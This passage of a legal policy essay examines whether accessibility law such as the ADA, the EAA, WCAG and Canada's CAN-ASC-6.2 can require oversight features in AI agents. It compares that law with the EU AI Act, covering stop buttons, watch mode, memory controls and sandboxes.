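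| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees; damages in some cases | Court orders | Repairs, sales bans and fines set by each country | Repairs, withdrawal from the market and large fines |

The AI Act is strongest in what it requires before release. Once the high-risk rules apply, the developer of a job interview agent that often mishears slurred speech must assess foreseeable risks and test the agent against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. Such tests suit software with variable output better than WCAG's pass-or-fail criteria do. Where relevant, the developer must also tell employers how well the agent performs for particular groups. The July amendments let companies use sensitive data, including health data, to look for bias when no other data will do, which could help them test with disabled speakers.

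The EAA also requires manufacturers to check a product before selling it, and federal agencies are supposed to test what they buy under Section 508. Those checks cover only accessibility, so a tester could complete them without checking whether an agent leaks private data. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the relevant standard for the AI Act's tests offers methods for measuring accuracy but doesn't set a minimum level. A developer could choose a low accuracy threshold for slurred speech, disclose it and perhaps still comply.

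Once the agent is in use, the AI Act requires the developer to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination against disabled applicants could qualify. The EAA requires reports of non-compliance, even for an unlabelled button that has harmed nobody, but not of harm from a product that meets every accessibility requirement. The ADA and Section 508 impose no general duty to report either non-compliance or harm. Gardhouse and colleagues expect companies reporting under the AI Act to struggle to establish what caused an incident when an agent combines a model, tools and other systems from several suppliers.

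The ADA offers individual applicants more than the AI Act does. A disabled applicant can ask the employer for a written interview as a reasonable accommodation, and sue if the employer refuses. The AI Act includes no comparable right to a different process, although a separate EU directive from 2000 requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled people.

The AI Act could give a claimant better evidence. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions will be able to demand an explanation of the system's role, whereas the plaintiffs suing Workday have had to rely largely on their rejections as evidence. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also obtain a developer's documentation through the authority that supervises the developer.

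Accessibility laws are much stronger than general AI laws for everyday consumer agents. A supermarket's ordering agent isn't high-risk, so the AI Act mostly requires it to identify itself as AI. Under the AI Act, a blind customer could receive an accessible notice that the agent is AI but still be unable to check her basket. The EAA covers the basket too, as does the ADA if the supermarket has physical stores in the United States.

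The AI Act's penalties are far larger than the €500 a day that Carrefour faced in France. If one company makes both an agent and its underlying model, the EU's AI Office will usually supervise the agent and can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover. But the Act gives customers no direct right to compensation. They can complain to the authorities, and approved consumer associations can sue on behalf of groups. In the United States, a customer with a claim under Title III can sue on her own.

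## Could accessibility law carry wider requirements on how agents behave?

Accessibility law can usually make a company fix a control that disabled people can't use, but it seldom makes the company provide one. This limits its use in governing AI agents more widely, because an agent may have no stop button or may never ask the user for approval.

### Regulating agents through their interfaces

Feng and colleagues want regulators to require certain features in the interfaces of AI agents. They examined 22 systems, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Code, by reading papers, watching demonstrations and trying the systems where they could. They took screenshots of the controls, grouped the ones that did similar jobs, and arrived at six patterns:

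- The agent shows its plan, reasoning and actions step by step.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over the task.
- In "watch mode", the agent handles sensitive pages, such as a bank's website, only under the user's direct supervision, and captures less of what is on the screen.
- The user can set rules, such as which actions need approval.
- The user can read, correct and delete what the agent remembers about them.
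- If the agent has deep control of a computer, the interface shows that it is working in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and whether the isolation is holding.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that a rule about the interface can force developers to change the underlying system. For example, a developer who must provide a stop button also has to build an agent that stops when the user presses it. Many developers already offer some of these features because customers like them, but Feng and colleagues still want rules, since a developer could later drop a feature for convenience or under market pressure.

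The study analyzes designs without testing them experimentally, so it doesn't show that the patterns reduce harm. Feng and colleagues cite the ADA and the EAA as legal precedents, but these mostly require companies to make existing interfaces usable by disabled people. They also cite laws that require marketing emails to include a way to unsubscribe, which are the better precedent because they make the sender add a feature for everyone.

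### A stop button

Suppose an American travel company with physical branches runs a booking agent on its website. A blind customer asks for a Friday flight, but her screen reader announces "Booking Thursday, 7 a.m." She wants to stop the agent before it pays. Whether accessibility law helps her depends on what is wrong with the agent's stop button.

| The stop button | Does she have a claim? |
|---|---|
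| Sighted customers can use it, but it has no label and doesn't work from a keyboard | Yes; it fails WCAG at level A, and she lacks a control that others have |
| No customer has one | Probably not, unless she needs one because of her disability |
| She can press it, but the agent ignores it for everyone | Probably not under accessibility law |
| It works, but she needs 20 seconds to reach it and the agent pays after ten | Arguably; she could ask for a longer wait or a keyboard shortcut as a reasonable modification |

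If an agent has no stop button for any customer, WCAG does little to require one. Its criterion on moving content may require a way to pause an animation, but not the booking that the animation represents, and an agent that can't be interrupted meets criterion 3.3.4 as long as the customer can cancel the purchase afterwards. A customer whose hand tremor makes him send messages before he has finished typing them would have a better argument under the ADA, because he needs to interrupt the agent for a reason that most customers don't share.

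The company could also respond to the blind customer's complaint by removing the stop button for everyone. She would then have the same access as other customers, but all customers would be less safe. A separate law requiring a stop button would prevent this, and accessibility law would ensure that disabled people could use the button.

The EU's AI Act will combine accessibility with requirements on how systems behave, for high-risk systems from December 2027. Article 14 requires developers to let the people overseeing a system halt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and Article 16 requires the system to be accessible. A blind recruiter overseeing a hiring system should therefore be able to stop it herself. The Act doesn't give the same right to a consumer using an agent to book a flight, because travel booking isn't a high-risk use.

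Taking over from the agent raises a more ordinary access problem. In two of the systems Feng and colleagues examined, Operator and a research browser called Orca, users took over by hovering a mouse pointer over the agent's browser or cursor. If a web-based agent offers no other way to take over, it fails WCAG's requirement that functions work from a keyboard.

### Plans, rules, memory and sandboxes

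Accessibility law doesn't generally require an agent to show its plans and actions either. If it does show them, a screen reader must be able to read them. A customer with a memory impairment could perhaps also ask for a written record of what the agent did, as an aid to communication. But as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, the steps an agent displays may not match how it reached its decision. No accessibility test would reveal the difference.

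If a company lets users set rules for its agent, the law would require the settings page to work with assistive technology, but it wouldn't require the company to offer those settings. A disabled user might get more through an individual request. Suppose a man whose bipolar disorder sometimes leads to spending sprees asks a shop's agent to hold any order over $200 until the next morning. He would be asking the shop to change its usual practice because of his disability, which resembles a request for a reasonable modification under the ADA. The shop could reply that he already has full access to its goods and is asking for protection, which the ADA doesn't require it to provide. No court appears to have decided such a case.

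Being able to edit an agent's memory matters particularly to disabled people because the agent may infer a disability they never disclosed. In the EU, data protection law is a better basis than accessibility law for demanding this feature, since it already gives people rights to see, correct and delete their personal data. Accessibility law would help mainly by requiring the memory page to be usable by disabled people.

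Accessibility law would help least with sandboxes. Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with the features that companies have the weakest commercial reasons to build, such as information about a sandbox's age and whether any activity has leaked out of it. Disabled users need this information no more than anyone else does, so they would have no special ground for demanding it.

### Safety steps that shut people out

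Watch mode is itself a barrier, because a blind person can't use an agent to pay bills if it will pay them only while the user watches the screen. Many other safety measures require users to see, react quickly or pass a visual test, so critics could fairly worry that new safety rules for agents would exclude some of the people who need agents most.

The National Federation of the Blind has already objected to a rule of this kind. Several state legislatures considered bills that would require a licensed driver in every fully autonomous car. In its *2024 Resolutions*, the federation protested that blind people could by then travel alone in driverless cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and that the bills would take this away. It still wanted driverless cars to be regulated, through a national framework passed by Congress that guaranteed equal access.

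The American Council of the Blind's *2026 Resolutions* (2026) raise a similar problem with security checks and urge Amazon to offer blind customers several accessible ways to verify their accounts instead of only one.

Accessibility law allows for both access and safety here. The ADA lets a business keep safety requirements that reflect actual risks, and a developer can often address the same risk in another way. For example, an agent could state the payee and the amount, then wait for the user to confirm by voice or keyboard. This might also protect sighted users better, since Feng and colleagues warn that people who only have to watch may become complacent. A legislator could avoid the problem by requiring that users be able to follow and stop a payment, without requiring them to do so by sight.

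### From one claimant to everyone

The "curb-cut effect" is the usual reply to another objection, that accessibility law benefits only the disabled people who use it. The effect is named after the ramps that disabled activists in Berkeley built into kerbs. People with pushchairs and luggage use the ramps too. Reid (2024), in *Feminist Cyberlaw*, gives captions as a modern example, because people also read them in noisy bars. An agent that waits longer for an answer could likewise help customers who are tired, distracted or speaking a second language.

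However, the benefits may spread less easily with software. Every customer can use a shop's ramp, but the shop can change a setting on one customer's account without changing anyone else's. Workplace law has a similar weakness. In *The Law & Political Economy of Disability Accommodations*, the legal scholar Shirley Lin argues that regulators turned accommodations into private exchanges between an employee and an employer, which limited their wider effect. For example, Reid recounts that before the pandemic, courts and the EEOC were often dismissive of disabled employees who asked to work from home. Remote work became normal because of COVID-19, not because of those earlier claims.

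A settlement can be broader than an individual modification because the parties can agree to terms that a judge might not impose. A disability organisation suing the travel company could ask it to keep an accessible stop button for all customers and test it after every major update. But the agreement would bind only those who signed it, and it would eventually expire.

Public purchasing could reach more people, because if a state required a stop button in contract terms like those in Massachusetts, the supplier might find it cheaper to sell the same version to everyone. Accessibility duties can also lead developers to add safeguards that the law doesn't require. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) is a case study of a developer who used AI agents to build software that repairs slides and PDFs to meet the Title II web rule. The software had to record which accessibility requirement prompted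 each change and what evidence supported the result. The rule doesn't require this kind of audit trail, but many people want one from agents. This is only one project, though, and the rule's postponement gives other public bodies less reason to commission similar software soon.

### Canada's standard for accessible and equitable AI

Canada has written much broader requirements into an accessibility standard, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2). Accessibility Standards Canada published it on 3 December 2025, according to OCAD University. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre at the university, chaired the committee that wrote it. Samuels notes in *Accessibility and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* that the public could comment on a draft from 6 March to 5 May.

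Part of the standard applies EN 301 549 to AI systems and their output. The rest covers how organisations choose, use and monitor AI. Among other things, an organisation that follows the standard must:

- make its AI systems perform comparably for disabled people and others, and report separate results for disabled people
- let anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision choose an equally complete and timely process that either uses no AI or has a person verify the decision
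- have neutral experts check a system's accessibility and fairness before buying it
- include terms that let it halt or end the contract if the system's accessibility or fairness deteriorates
- keep a public register of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers
- stop using a system that no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria until the problem is fixed.

If a bank's voice agent started misunderstanding customers with slurred speech after an update, the standard would require the bank to switch the agent off until it was repaired. An American customer would probably have to sue to get the same result.

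Some of these provisions don't depend on disability. Clients, employees and "other impacted individuals" can ask for the human process. Organisations must also give public notice before using any AI system, including one that doesn't directly affect disabled people. An accessibility standard can therefore contain general rules on AI, but this one doesn't require that customers be able to interrupt an agent mid-task.

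The committee wanted alternatives to AI decisions because some disabled people are so far from the statistical average that a system will misjudge them even if its training data represents disabled people in proportion to their numbers. The standard calls this "statistical discrimination". Better data doesn't solve it, so an organisation may not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions unless they give informed consent and have an equivalent alternative.

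Neither Accessibility Standards Canada nor any other Canadian authority can enforce the standard, according to Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*. The word "shall" in the standard marks what an organisation must do to conform, not a legal duty. The agency can recommend the standard to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, which could lead to binding rules for federally regulated organisations such as banks and airlines. There is no sign that this has happened yet. A buyer can already make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

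A court would still find parts of it hard to apply. It doesn't define "comparably" with a number, so a bank could argue that a voice agent that made twice as many errors for disabled customers was close enough. The committee deliberately left the technical details to later guidance because disabled people's needs vary and AI changes quickly.

### Slow standards and defensive design

Precise standards lag behind products, as WCAG's gaps show. A regulator could keep the legal duty general and update the technical guidance often.

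*Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of people who develop AI products, found that decisions affecting disabled users can also be made outside accessibility roles, for example in model development and safety evaluation. This division of decisions could matter more than how slowly standards develop. If a customer complains that an agent misunderstands her, the complaint may go to staff who can relabel a button but have no say over the model.

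Companies might also respond to new duties by offering less, since those duties would give repeat plaintiffs more to sue over. The University of California, Berkeley, made a similar decision in 2017, when it withdrew more than 20,000 free lecture recordings from public view after the Justice Department found that much of its online content was inaccessible.

A developer has some reason to keep a stop button, because customers would miss it. But customers might not notice if the developer removed an activity log that they rarely open. Accessibility law can't do much to prevent that, so legislators who consider the log essential would have to require it directly.

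### Political support

Disability law also depends on governments that are willing to defend it. In 2024, 17 American states sued to have Section 504 declared unconstitutional. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) reports that 11 have since withdrawn, and that the other six now challenge the duty to serve disabled people in their communities instead of in institutions. In June 2026 the Justice Department argued in a memorandum that neither Section 504 nor Title II imposes that duty on states toward people with mental disabilities. These disputes show that a president or a group of states can weaken a disability law that had seemed secure, though the disputes aren't about software.

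General AI laws are no safer from politics. The European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* criticises the 2026 amendments to the AI Act for rolling back many of the Act's safeguards for fundamental rights. Disability laws have at least one political advantage in the organised groups that defend them. The National Federation of the Blind says its campaigning led the states to withdraw from the lawsuit. That is its own account, but its members did lobby the attorneys general of all nine states that renewed the lawsuit in January, and three of those states then withdrew.

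### Harms that accessibility law can't reach

The objection that accessibility law has no bearing on large-scale harms is mostly correct. The law doesn't even cover many small failures, because a fully accessible agent could still make them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

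Accessibility law is even less able to prevent deliberate misuse. A better stop button would not help against a criminal who uses an agent to attack a hospital's computers, because he would not want to press it. The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models includes extensive measures on misuse and cybersecurity, but accessibility law has no comparable measures. The patterns that Feng and colleagues identified can protect users from their own agents, but they protect other people much less.

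### What disability organisations want from their laws

No disability organisation appears to have taken a position on using accessibility law to govern AI agents in general. A lawsuit in Portland, Oregon, suggests why they might be wary. In 2022, nine disabled people and a carer sued the city under the ADA because homeless people's tents blocked the pavements (Claims Journal, 2022). Wheelchair users who couldn't get past the tents had a real grievance. But the Portland Mercury pointed out that the complaint also criticised the city's politics and never mentioned disabled people who lived in tents themselves. In a 2019 count, 62 percent of the county's unsheltered people said they had a disability.

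A speaker at a Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund event, recorded in *Fighting The Criminalization of Unhoused People with Disability Rights* (2023), raised the use of the ADA against camping. As the title indicates, though, the event's purpose was to use disability rights to oppose the criminalisation of unhoused people. The organisation therefore seems willing to apply disability rights to a wider social problem when the aim is to protect disabled people.

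Legal scholars disagree about whether advocates should promote accessibility by pointing to its benefits for non-disabled people. Reid thinks this is dangerous because non-disabled people's support tends to fade once they have what they need. Captions became common on television, for example, but for years they were full of errors and gaps. A hearing person in a bar could tolerate these more easily than a deaf viewer who had no other way to follow the programme. Reid cites the opposing view of Elizabeth Emens, who argues that highlighting the wider benefits has moral and practical value.

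Reid's warning applies to a stop button. If regulators required one as a general safety feature, developers might design it for a sighted person with a mouse and neglect the customer who needs 20 seconds to reach it. Reid also cites the design scholar Alex Haagaard, who observes that institutions remove physical and sensory barriers more willingly than cognitive ones, and are least willing to remove barriers of time. Developers may therefore label the button for screen readers long before they make the agent wait for people who need more time.

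In *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People*, Zong and Elavsky (2026) add that companies could use the language of inclusion to defend controversial AI products. They want disability advocates to lead decisions about how AI changes shared infrastructure, so that disabled people's needs are met even when they don't match a technology company's.

The National Federation of the Blind makes more specific demands in its 2026 resolutions, which cover AI hiring tools, AI coding tools and the code they produce, and delivery robots. It wants the robots to give audible signals so that blind pedestrians know they are there. The Federation has previously won a general rule on how machines behave, but through a new statute. Blind pedestrians couldn't hear hybrid and electric cars coming, so it worked with carmakers and Congress on the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act, which became law in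 2011. The Act requires these cars to make a sound, which can warn any pedestrian who isn't looking. The regulation that followed left out vehicles over 10,000 pounds, and in 2024 the Federation was still asking the government to include electric buses.
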